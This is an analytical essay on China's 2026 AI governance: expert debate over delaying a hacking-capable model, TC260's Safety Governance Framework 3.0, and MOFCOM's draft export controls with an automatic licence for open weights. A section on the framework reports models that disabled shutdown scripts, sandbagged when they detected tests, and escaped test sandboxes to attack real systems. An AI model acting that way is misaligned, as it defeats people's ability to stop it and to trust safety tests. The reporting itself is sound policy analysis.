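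The ChinaTalk discussion centred on the same problem. Sheehan said China might handle a model like Mythos by copying Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software. Government bodies and critical infrastructure would get the model first, then large companies, and eventually the full weights would be released to everyone. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, also expected a delay to allow time for repairs, and noted that a model that finds flaws can help fix them.

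The host, Jordan Schneider, thought both men were too relaxed. He argued that if models keep improving quickly, China may not have secured its hospitals and banks when the two months are up, and the next model will have found new flaws by then. The delay would grow to six months, and eventually the security agencies would stop agreeing to publish. Sheehan and Xu are more convincing about the first dangerous model, because the CAC already has a channel for dealing with developers, but Schneider's objection is stronger for later models. An orderly delay ends in publication only if defenders catch up, and nobody in the discussion could show that they would.

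### What kind of danger officials have in mind

Rebecca Arcesati left open whether the talk of export controls came from concern about alignment or about leaking know-how. Trivium's July note suggests a third motive, fear that outsiders will attack China with its own models. An official worried about alignment would want the earliest tests, before the developer used a model even internally, because a system that escapes its operators' control is dangerous before anyone downloads it. Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina collection that she would watch whether the speech led to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

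Xiaomeng Lu attributed the change in tone to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw foundation model safety as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have more reason to engage with dangers that worry people abroad, including in countries where China hopes to sell AI. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Her explanation also depends on how officials measure the gap. If they accept Liang's estimate of two years rather than Silicon Valley's six months, they may think they can put the problem off.

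The sharpest disagreement is between Graylin and Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same collection. Graylin spoke to people close to the regulators, who described safety in practice as security and control of information and paid little attention to biological or chemical misuse. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far in Beijing, but that proposals against criminals with cyber or biological weapons had a better chance. Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and one leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo also described a growing network of institutes that test models for serious dangers.

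Triolo and Graylin can both be right, because they were describing different people. Triolo's evidence comes mostly from researchers, and Graylin's from companies and people around the regulators. Triolo found little public evidence that the most capable testing institute could demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affected approval. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that the CAC does get access to models before they launch as public services, but that the required tests are mostly about content. He expected the CAC to add tests for hacking, and said one of its recent campaigns had already made MiniMax add safeguards against malicious code.

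Graylin also suggested three possible reasons why the laboratories reported no pressure while the press reported coming restrictions: the companies might not know about the plans, officials might disagree among themselves, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first explanation does not work for Alibaba and Z.ai, which attended the meetings, according to Reuters. The other two were plausible at the end of August. MOFCOM was leading the talks, the CAC had the channel for testing, and the people who knew most about dangerous capabilities worked for neither agency.

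## September 2026: the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

On 14 September 2026, two months after the Shanghai speech, TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes the dangers of AI and suggests how governments, developers and users should address them. The date does not indicate urgency, since TC260 had also published the first two versions in September. According to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance with companies, research institutes and specialist bodies, including the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Center. The framework is therefore a good guide to what people around the CAC worried about that autumn, but a weaker guide to the concerns of MOFCOM, which led the talks on overseas access to Chinese models.

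Like its predecessors, the framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies against. His interview appeared in Chinese as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) and in a shorter English version as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework gives CAC inspectors a list they could cite when enforcing the Interim Measures, which require providers to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and training data but do not say what counts as effective.

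Guidance can also become a standard. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry groups collect examples of good practice, pass on incident reports and write standards for their members, some of which may later become industry or national standards. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI became a national standard in 2025.

### What TC260 took from the speech

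The preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) presents TC260's work as part of the search for correct answers to AI's four "questions of the age" (时代之问), a reference to the questions Xi asked in Shanghai, but does not address them one by one. The framework's principle of "agile governance" comes closest to answering Xi's question of how governance can keep up. Under this principle, regulators should follow the technology closely, respond quickly and "run alongside" developers, adjusting the rules as they go.

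TC260 borrowed more directly in its principle on preventing loss of control, which repeats Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, including the verb "promote the building of". Xi addressed that call to every country, while TC260 put it in a document written largely for Chinese companies. The change of audience is only partial, because the principle also mentions international consensus.

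TC260 had already added the principle in Framework 2.0, China Daily (2025) reported, and Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap". The committee's experts had made loss of control a heading ten months before Xi used the term in Shanghai. This fits Sheehan's account of how phrases from expert documents enter Xi's speeches, and Framework 3.0 shows them returning to expert documents with more authority.

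TC260 also names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi had celebrated in his July speech, as an authoritative platform for international work on AI safety. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), China wants the organisation to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms.

TC260 went further than Xi on the speed of AI. Xi had said that faster progress requires more control. TC260 gives a reason to expect faster progress, writing that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. A model can help its developers build a better model sooner, and that model can then do the same. TC260 writes that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. This is unusually direct for a Chinese official document, but the preface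 sets no threshold for such acceleration and does not say what a developer should do on noticing it.

### Three classes of risk

TC260 keeps the three classes of risk from the earlier versions and updates what belongs in them.

| Class | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment | Invented facts, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors |
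| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use | An agent that exceeds its permissions, a robot that injures someone, automated cyberattacks |
| Secondary | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that escapes human control |

Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" covers the first and last rows. TC260 puts misuse in the row between them, so the committee's categories don't show whether Xi was worried about hackers.

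Inherent risks also include supply cut-offs, which few foreign safety researchers would put on such a list. TC260 accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, and lists this alongside backdoors and unreliable hardware. The word *anquan* is broad enough that an official could cite the same framework to demand better safeguards in a model or more Chinese chips in a data centre.

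Wen thinks the biggest change from earlier versions is the attention to AI that takes actions, because what an agent does online now has consequences in the physical world. The new version has separate sections on agents and on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

### Open and closed models

TC260 lists faults in both closed and open models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. One company designs a closed model's safeguards, and the rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. The safeguards may also misjudge a situation. Users can remove, weaken or get round an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot update or repair every copy. The chair's statement in Shanghai had not mentioned this difficulty with open models.

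Even so, TC260 does not conclude that closed models are safer. Its complaint about poor judgement recalls Hugging Face's experience in July, when the leading commercial models refused to help the company investigate an attack and GLM-5.2 helped instead. For a Chinese bank that wants to examine its own security, a model it can inspect and adjust may well be the safer choice. By listing the faults of both open and closed models, the committee gave ministries that favour open source a safety document they can cite.

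Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern in Framework 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. According to Wen in China Daily, the 2026 text also calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem and supply chains. "Management" could cover anything from checking downloaded components for backdoors to reviewing weights before publication. Its practical meaning will depend largely on which agency takes it up.

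### Models that deceive their testers

The experts at TC260 evidently share the international concern about alignment, though in July Arcesati had found no clear sign that China's leaders did. They write that a model with poor safety alignment in training may not really understand the rules it is supposed to follow. To complete a task, such a model may break rules, take over permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

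A separate box gives three kinds of example, drawn from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, deliberately performed worse and concealed what they had done.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of it and attacked real systems outside.

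TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely resembles that attack, which an escaped OpenAI model had carried out. The committee concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to control and interrupt a system and the validity of safety tests. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, regulators learn little from a good result, and a rule that allows a model to be published once it passes is only as reliable as the tester's ability to catch the deception.

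The framework is stronger evidence of official interest in misbehaving AI than anything in the speech, but it comes from a technical committee that cannot require laboratories to run tests. It does not refute Graylin's view that proposals about loss of control would not get far in Beijing, because that view concerned binding policy.

### Hacking, biology and the talks with Washington

TC260 describes three ways in which AI disrupts cybersecurity. People with little skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Defences built on fixed rules and known malware samples fail against attacks that adapt. And an agent with a legitimate goal may break into a system to reach it without being told to. The committee also writes that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of the test and connected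 to outside networks.

The committee adds that AI is developing unevenly and that this disturbs the balance of power in cyberspace, a fear Mythos had already raised among Chinese officials. The passage supports restricting open weights, because anyone could use a capable model to attack. It also supports releasing them, because defenders without such a model may fall behind, and an open Chinese model is the easiest one for a Chinese power company to obtain.

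A few days before the framework came out, the CAC warned about loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter of 10 September. Over the summer, Graylin's contacts close to the regulators had said officials showed little interest in biological misuse. The warning suggests either that their information was out of date or that the CAC was changing its mind.

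Diplomacy may also have played a part, since the same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter discussed signals ahead of talks with the United States. Pathogens and runaway AI systems threaten both countries, which makes them easier to raise with Washington than censorship or chips. The CAC's motive matters less if it goes on to write a test for biological risk. A warning alone would not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing any of that summer's models.

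Xi visited the White House later in September. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) lists two results on AI: a "Super Intelligence" dialogue between the governments, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow AI development, so the talks placed no new limit on what Chinese companies may train or publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for frontier development to slow worldwide, with China's cooperation, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). The incident channel could still affect China's domestic rules. If a model broke out of a test at a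 Chinese laboratory, officials would need the laboratory to tell them quickly so that they could alert Washington, and a duty to report incidents would be the obvious way to ensure that.

### Grading an open model that can hack

TC260 wants the strictness of any measure to match the level of risk. It introduced grading in Framework 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and the current principles are in Appendix 1 of the new version. The committee's three main grading dimensions are the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

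A hypothetical model can find an unknown flaw in a program and write the code to exploit it. Its developer could offer it to ten banks through a controlled service or publish the weights.

| Dimension | Service for ten banks | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Known: the banks check their own software | Unknown: a university course, a bank or a criminal group |
| Level of intelligence | High, with safeguards the developer can update | At least as high, with safeguards users can remove |
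| Scale | The developer counts the users and can limit them | The developer can neither count nor limit them |

The service is fairly easy to grade. The model is powerful and the setting is sensitive, but the scale is small and the developer can intervene. The published weights are harder to grade because other people decide the setting and scale after the release, so whoever grades them has to assume both.

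The three dimensions allow an official to grade an open model in two ways, which lead to very different policies on open source. The official could assume the worst plausible use, in which case almost any open model that is good at hacking would receive a high grade, and the matching measure might be a delay or a decision to keep the weights closed. The official could instead grade each use separately, but then a university and a bank would face different requirements for the same weights, and publishing them would not be graded at all. The dimensions suit hosted services much better than weights, as the Interim Measures did in 2023.

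A model's level of intelligence is also hard to establish. TC260 describes models that perform worse when they detect that they are being tested. An open model can also improve after release if users retrain it or connect it to better tools, so a grade assigned at release may soon be out of date.

### Tests, sandboxes and responsibility

The CAC's Data and Technology Support Center helped draft the framework. Wang Zhiwei, a division head there, told state media that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. These gaps matter for open models because a company that downloads weights takes on any hidden problems in them, and it needs to know how easily its users could break the safeguards.

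In the same CNR report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described a system in which the company assesses its own product, an outside organisation verifies the result and the regulator carries out spot checks. Testing continues after launch and changes with the technology. This would improve on a filing system in which the provider writes its own questions, provided the outside organisation has the skill to test for dangerous abilities and the company does not choose the most lenient one.

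The framework also relies on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under supervision and within limits, and the regulator tolerates mistakes it might otherwise punish. For example, a developer might give a new agent to 500 volunteers for three months, report every failure and fix the faults before a general launch. This works only if the developer can end the trial. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are public, so an open model has to be tested in the sandbox before its weights are released.

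TC260 distinguishes the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users. Its guidelines similarly have separate parts for research and development, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. According to CNR, companies should build safety into each step from design to retirement.

A company that modifies a downloaded model can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a hospital software firm in Chengdu might retrain an open model on medical records and sell it as an assistant for doctors. The firm would be developing a model, deploying an application and running a service, so it would have reason to follow the guidelines for all three. The doctors would be users. The laboratory that published the original weights may not know that the product exists, and it could not repair the assistant if the retraining had damaged its safeguards. Placing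 duties on whoever modifies the model is sensible, but it depends on finding them, and Chinese regulators can find a firm in Chengdu more easily than an anonymous user abroad.

### Agents and their permissions

Appendix 2, the longest of the three appendices, sets out a separate risk management framework for AI agents. In the main text, TC260 divides agent risks into four groups, all of which could affect an AI agent that buys parts for a factory. A thief who steals the agent's credentials can place orders in the factory's name. The agent may misinterpret its goal and buy the cheapest parts instead of safe ones. A supplier could tamper with a tool the agent uses to compare prices. An attacker could also plant false information in the agent's memory, so that weeks later it treats a fraudulent company as legitimate.

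The committee had prepared for the framework earlier in the year with a 90-page report on agent safety. According to AI Safety in China, the report identified 11 threats and suggested limiting how independently agents can act and giving people ways to intervene. Most were everyday operational threats, such as data leaks or one failure causing others.

Rules on agents could affect open models in a way that rules on chatbots do not. An agent's abilities depend on its model and on the accounts, tools and permissions its operator gives it. A factory that downloads an open model from the internet to run an agent still controls that agent's accounts, tools and permissions. It can, for example, require a manager's approval for any payment above 10,000 yuan. This gives a regulator some influence over open models without restricting their publication, at least where the operator is a company in China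 that wants to follow the rules.

### Development as the "first task"

TC260 opens the framework's principles with a sentence that bears directly on Trivium's reading. The sentence gives development and security equal emphasis, calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务), and makes preventing risk the starting point and end goal of the work. Taken literally, it does not rank the two goals consistently.

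The Party has called development its first task for decades, and TC260 used the same formula in Framework 1.0 in 2024, so its use in Framework 3.0 does not signal a new decision to favour growth. But the committee kept the formula in 2026, after Mythos and Xi's warning about loss of control, which suggests that the leadership had not told officials to put stability above growth. The framework would have been a natural place to drop the wording after such an instruction, especially since the CAC, which supervised the text, has more reason than most agencies to put control first.

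The more detailed principles suggest how the two goals fit together. For ordinary work, TC260 wants tolerance, sandboxes and room for mistakes. For risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security or the survival of humanity, it wants prompt action to protect a bottom line. It also presents good risk control as a way to support innovation. Wen rejects a fixed balance and would strengthen safety measures as risks emerge. On this account, development has priority until the danger reaches a certain level, after which security does.

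The ranking in Trivium's weekly note, which puts stability before development, fits only part of this scheme. A delay to protect the power grid would be consistent with both the note and the framework. But the framework does not support the stronger claim that stability comes before development in general. Schaefer's version for DigiChina, which set development beside stability, is closer to the framework. The framework's effect on model releases depends largely on where officials place the bottom line. If a model that can write working attacks does not cross it, companies would remain free to publish most of what they released in 2026. If such a model does cross it, the framework could justify keeping China's best models closed, even though it calls development the first task.

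## October 2026: export controls on large models and the exception for open source

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed to treat publishing a very large model's weights as a technology export that needs a licence. In the same package, they promised to grant that licence almost as soon as an application is filed. Within days, Chinese commentators were arguing over whether the country had adopted an "AI ban".

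### A draft list and a duty already in force

MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) combines a draft with a binding order. In the draft, the two ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. Under the order, companies have had to register with MOFCOM since 16 October before they export any technology on the draft list. This requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

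The announcement sets no date for the revised catalogue. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which reviews the draft item by item, records no final catalogue or amended draft on the ministry's pages as of 28 October. The proposed licences, including the automatic ones, apply only once a final text takes effect.

China has two systems for controlling technology exports, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun explain in *AI 企业出海（三）*. The Export Control Law covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, while the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law. A Trivium China recap, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, describes the dual-use system as Beijing's tool for retaliation, for example through limits on critical minerals, and the catalogue as a quieter instrument, used since 2001 for civilian know-how that matters to China's industrial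 competitiveness.

MOFCOM chose a less conspicuous way to control AI exports. The catalogue has one list of technologies that companies may not export from China and a much longer list of those they may export with permission. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 revision, in which the ministries added battery manufacturing. CSET's editors saw this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in batteries.

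Under the registration order, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign entity become its owner or actual controller. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The form mainly covers the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. A MOFCOM spokesperson said in published answers to reporters that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed, and must also register exports they had begun but not finished.

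Posting weights under the MIT licence presumably counts as licensing them for use abroad, since it lets anyone in the world use them. The form suits a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination and usually no price.

### What the draft prohibits and what it restricts

Of the 40 technologies, the ministries would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict 26. The main AI items are as follows.

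| Subject | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service |
| Size and rank of models | None | Models that meet any one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
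| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities |
| Hardware | None | AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging, and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerator cards |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories from Chinese data law. Core data concern national security and the lifelines of the economy, and important data form the tier below. A small model trained on core data would therefore fall under the export ban, while China's most capable model would not if it was trained only on ordinary data. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that "core large models" were in the prohibited category, but in the draft "core" describes the data, not the model's importance.

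Rong (2026) gives the thresholds for agents in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang. An agent technology would need a licence if it can divide a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. It would also need one if it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, provided it meets some further conditions on speed and success. Coding agents already work through long software projects, so the 20-step threshold could cover ordinary commercial products.

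The two hacking items may be the hardest to apply. The ministries would allow licensed exports of technology for finding security flaws and forbid exports of technology for writing malicious code, but a good general-purpose model can help with both. According to RANE's *China: Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), GLM-5.2 is almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson's answers are compatible with classifying models by what they can do, which could put the next strong coding model on the prohibited list, or by what the developer built them for, which would put only dedicated hacking tools there.

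Companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies, but nobody may export prohibited ones. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in consultations on the draft, explained this difference in Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The exception for open source provides an automatic licence, so it would presumably not help a developer whose model is prohibited from export because it was trained on core data.

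### Three tests for a large model

A large model becomes restricted if it meets any one of three tests in the draft's annex, which Token Runner lists:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability reaches a "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

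A common rule of thumb gives the training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each weight should change. In many recent models, the active parameters are a small part of the total.

For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 40 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the limit.

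| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Result on size and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not restricted |
| 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Restricted by its parameters |
| 1 trillion | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Restricted by its compute |

The 2.5-trillion-parameter model took no more computation to train than the smallest one, yet it needs a licence. The compute test only weakly constrains sparse models like these. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters at each step, so Z.ai would have had to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The rule of thumb covers a single pass through the training text. Later training by trial and error can add substantially to the total, but probably not enough to reach 10^26.

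The parameter test applies to several existing models. Beijing News reported in September that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion. Rong also lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The ministry has not named any model.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to meet either numerical threshold, but Rong places it in the global top ten. GLM-5.2 is even smaller and ranked third on one index in June. The ranking test therefore covers the efficient models on which Chinese companies have built their reputation. It also adjusts as models improve, whereas a fixed number of operations will seem low in a few years.

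The top-ten test is awkward to apply, though. Public evaluations rank models differently, so a company could cite one that places its model outside the top ten. An unreleased model has no independent ranking, so its developer would have to guess its rank from internal tests before publishing it. Rankings also change over time, so an unchanged model that needs a licence in October may not need one in January if better models have pushed it out of the top ten.

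### A restricted model's routes abroad

Suppose a developer in Shanghai has trained the 2.5-trillion-parameter model and a bank in Brazil wants to use it. According to the spokesperson, the test is whether restricted technology leaves China. That depends on where the weights go and who holds them.

| Route | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website or hosted software | The model's answers | Not covered |
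| The developer's own cloud in Brazil | Weights, which the developer still holds | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| The bank's own servers | Weights, which the bank now holds | Covered; the developer applies for a licence |
| A new open-source release | Weights, which anyone can download | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| A model already public | Nothing new | Not covered |

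Most Chinese AI companies sell access to models through interfaces and apps, so they could serve foreign customers as before. Small versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the controls, even though their weights leave China. This is probably because a model cut down to fit on a phone is much weaker than the original.

The licensing procedure is lighter for releasing a model's weights to everyone than for selling them to one customer. If the developer sends the bank a private copy, officials examine an ordinary application and can refuse it. If the developer publishes the same weights worldwide, the licence is automatic, and the bank can then install the model without a licence because the technology is already public.

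Exempting open-source models from the export controls makes little sense if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the bank is much easier to watch than the anonymous public. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to prevent private deals that give a foreign buyer a model its Chinese competitors lack, whereas every company in China can also use a published model.

The exclusion for public technology has limits. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that past open releases are out of scope and that future ones can receive an automatic licence. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so Rong concludes that it does not qualify as public technology. If a company publishes one version of a model and keeps a stronger one private, presumably only the published version falls outside the controls. Published weights also reveal little about how the developer collected its data or ran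 the training, so the developer might still need a licence to sell those methods abroad.

Brazil's membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization could help too. The ministry promises members "more convenience and support" for technology exports that serve joint training, technology sharing and rule-making, though a commercial sale to a bank may not qualify.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

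DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that both had completed registration and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

The companies registered by telling MOFCOM what they intended to export, and the announcement does not require officials to decide anything before the export goes ahead. Registration is therefore not an approval, although *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, calls it China's "new approval" for global use of the models.

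Kendra Schaefer had warned of long delays at MOFCOM, so their absence in the first week is informative. But the two registrations are poor evidence of how officials would handle a licence, because for a registration they only receive a form and have no decision to delay. The ministry also had good reason to register two famous companies quickly while foreign customers were worried about a ban. A less prominent developer with a new and stronger model would be a better test.

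### From the July consultations to the October draft

The draft followed months of talks with the industry, including talks on overseas access that Reuters reported in early July. Later that month the Financial Times reported on MOFCOM's consultations with leading AI and chip companies. OODA Loop's summary of the consultations, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, cites two people involved who said the aim was to keep advanced technologies and star start-ups from "being acquired by the west". The ministry also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of important training data.

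Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* lists the other proposals: less foreign access to model weights, limits on making Chinese-designed chips overseas, and closer scrutiny of acquisitions. TechRepublic warned on 22 July 2026, in *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, that the controls could reshape how Chinese AI companies share technology abroad.

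The ministries addressed all of these subjects in October but were more lenient on two. New open weights would get an automatic licence, and so would companies that send chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture. China has good reason to be lenient on chip designs, because its designers may need overseas factories for chips they cannot yet make at home. The ministries were firmer on acquisitions. A change to a foreign controller already triggers registration, and it is the only trigger that has little to do with a company's ordinary software sales.

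Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, lawyers at Dacheng who joined the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria for some AI items as the industry developed, and that the published version includes many of the companies' suggestions. The companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply. Regulators had softened the generative AI rules in 2023 and the AI companion rules in 2026 after hearing from companies, but they made those changes between the public draft and the final text. This time much of the bargaining took place before they published the draft, so the final catalogue may differ less from it.

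Yuyuan Tantian also reports that work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, so Xi's Shanghai speech cannot have started it. Officials may have used the speech to settle the wording or justify the result, and the spokesperson repeated several of Xi's phrases, including "inherent and secondary risks". But the draft is better evidence of a policy already under way when Xi spoke than of ministries carrying out his instructions.

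### A light filing or a gate

The ministry's promises suggest that the controls may be mild. Its spokesperson said the companies could essentially "file and export at once" (即报即出) when they release AI technology as open source, and that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Yuyuan Tantian noted that the ministry said more about what it would leave alone than about what it would control. On this view, MOFCOM wants to know what is leaving the country, and the paperwork takes developers of open models little time.

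A comparison with the United States makes the mild reading less convincing. In January 2025 the American government issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which included export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The controls used the same figure of 10^26 operations but applied only to closed weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the framework that May. Chinese officials knew the design. CCID, a think tank linked to the industry ministry, translated the main points in a bulletin of 19 May 2025 in the hope of helping "relevant departments", and a MOFCOM website carries the translation. MOFCOM and the science ministry still included new open releases in their own controls, though they made the licence easy to get.

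Under the Interim Measures, a laboratory that only posted weights was at most a borderline case, and officials who wanted to stop it had to rely on informal pressure. Under the draft, the laboratory would be exporting a restricted technology. Officials could stop the next release without a new law or list by withdrawing the automatic licence from models above some level, or by adding a condition such as a hacking test, while leaving the rest of the catalogue unchanged. The ministry has said that it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, although its example was removing outdated items.

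Advance notice matters even if officials have no power to refuse a release, because by the time a model appears on Hugging Face it is too late to intervene. Registration gives officials at least a few hours to call the developer before the release. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary describes export management as a national capability that should let regulators identify and cut off particular transfers that could endanger national security, which it calls "targeted interception" (定向拦截).

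MOFCOM lacks the expertise to recognize a dangerous model. The main items on the registration form are the parties, destinations, uses and prices, not safety test results, so an official could read a complete form for a model that can attack power stations and find nothing unusual. MOFCOM would have to rely on the CAC or a testing institute to judge the risk, but the spokesperson did not describe any arrangement for this.

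The mild reading is right about what a developer has to do now, which is to file, and the harsher one is right about what officials could easily do later, since the draft already contains the legal provisions for controlling releases. The arrangement also resembles the staged release that Schaefer guessed at in July, except that she imagined a licence officials might refuse. If MOFCOM delays a major open release or attaches conditions to an automatic licence, the draft will have become what she predicted.

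### Safety, leakage and bargaining power

The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for adding AI to the list. Attackers could use AI that writes malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and the danger would be greater if "non-state actors" obtained it. The ministry wanted to keep AI "always under human control". The proposed bans on exporting malware technology and certain pathogen-related technology fit this explanation well, which makes it credible.

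The control on large models fits poorly with the rest of the AI list because its tests measure size, effort and rank, not danger. A modest model trained to design toxins could stay below all three thresholds, while a harmless model that writes excellent poetry and has more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence. Export controls also don't stop a criminal from using a dangerous model inside China.

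The spokesperson's wording supports the same reading. In explaining the whole revision, which also covers solar panels, the spokesperson spoke of preventing "loss of control" (失控) of technology and its improper spread. Since solar panels can't act on their own, the phrase here can only mean that China loses control over who has the technology, which is the older industrial sense of the term. The spokesperson later mentioned the risk of AI itself spreading and getting out of control, so the document uses the word in at least two ways.

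Concern about technology leaking abroad explains more of the list. Chinese companies dominate solar manufacturing and are strong in new drugs, and the ministries listed advanced know-how in both fields alongside AI. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would help keep other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues wrote in April that regulators were already looking at more than changes of ownership when AI technology crossed the border.

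Rong traces the policy to Manus, a start-up that moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, months before Meta announced the purchase that Beijing later blocked. In August 2026 Manus said it was independent again. A research institute at Fudan University mocked such relocations as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that the company washes off its Chinese origins. The State Council's rules on overseas investment, in force since 1 July, cover the people and shares in such a deal. In Rong's account, the new catalogue determines which technologies count as national assets. With the catalogue in force, officials who wanted to stop a similar deal could cite a published list instead of improvising after the sale.

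The spokesperson's other stated aim, encouraging open source and sharing, is a more likely reason for the exception than stopping leaks, which would not explain letting everyone have the weights of China's best models. Under a strict rule on weights, China would have lost foreign users and weakened its claim that it shares AI while Washington withholds it. The ministries seem to have protected the methods, the companies and the private copies of models, while leaving published models unrestricted.

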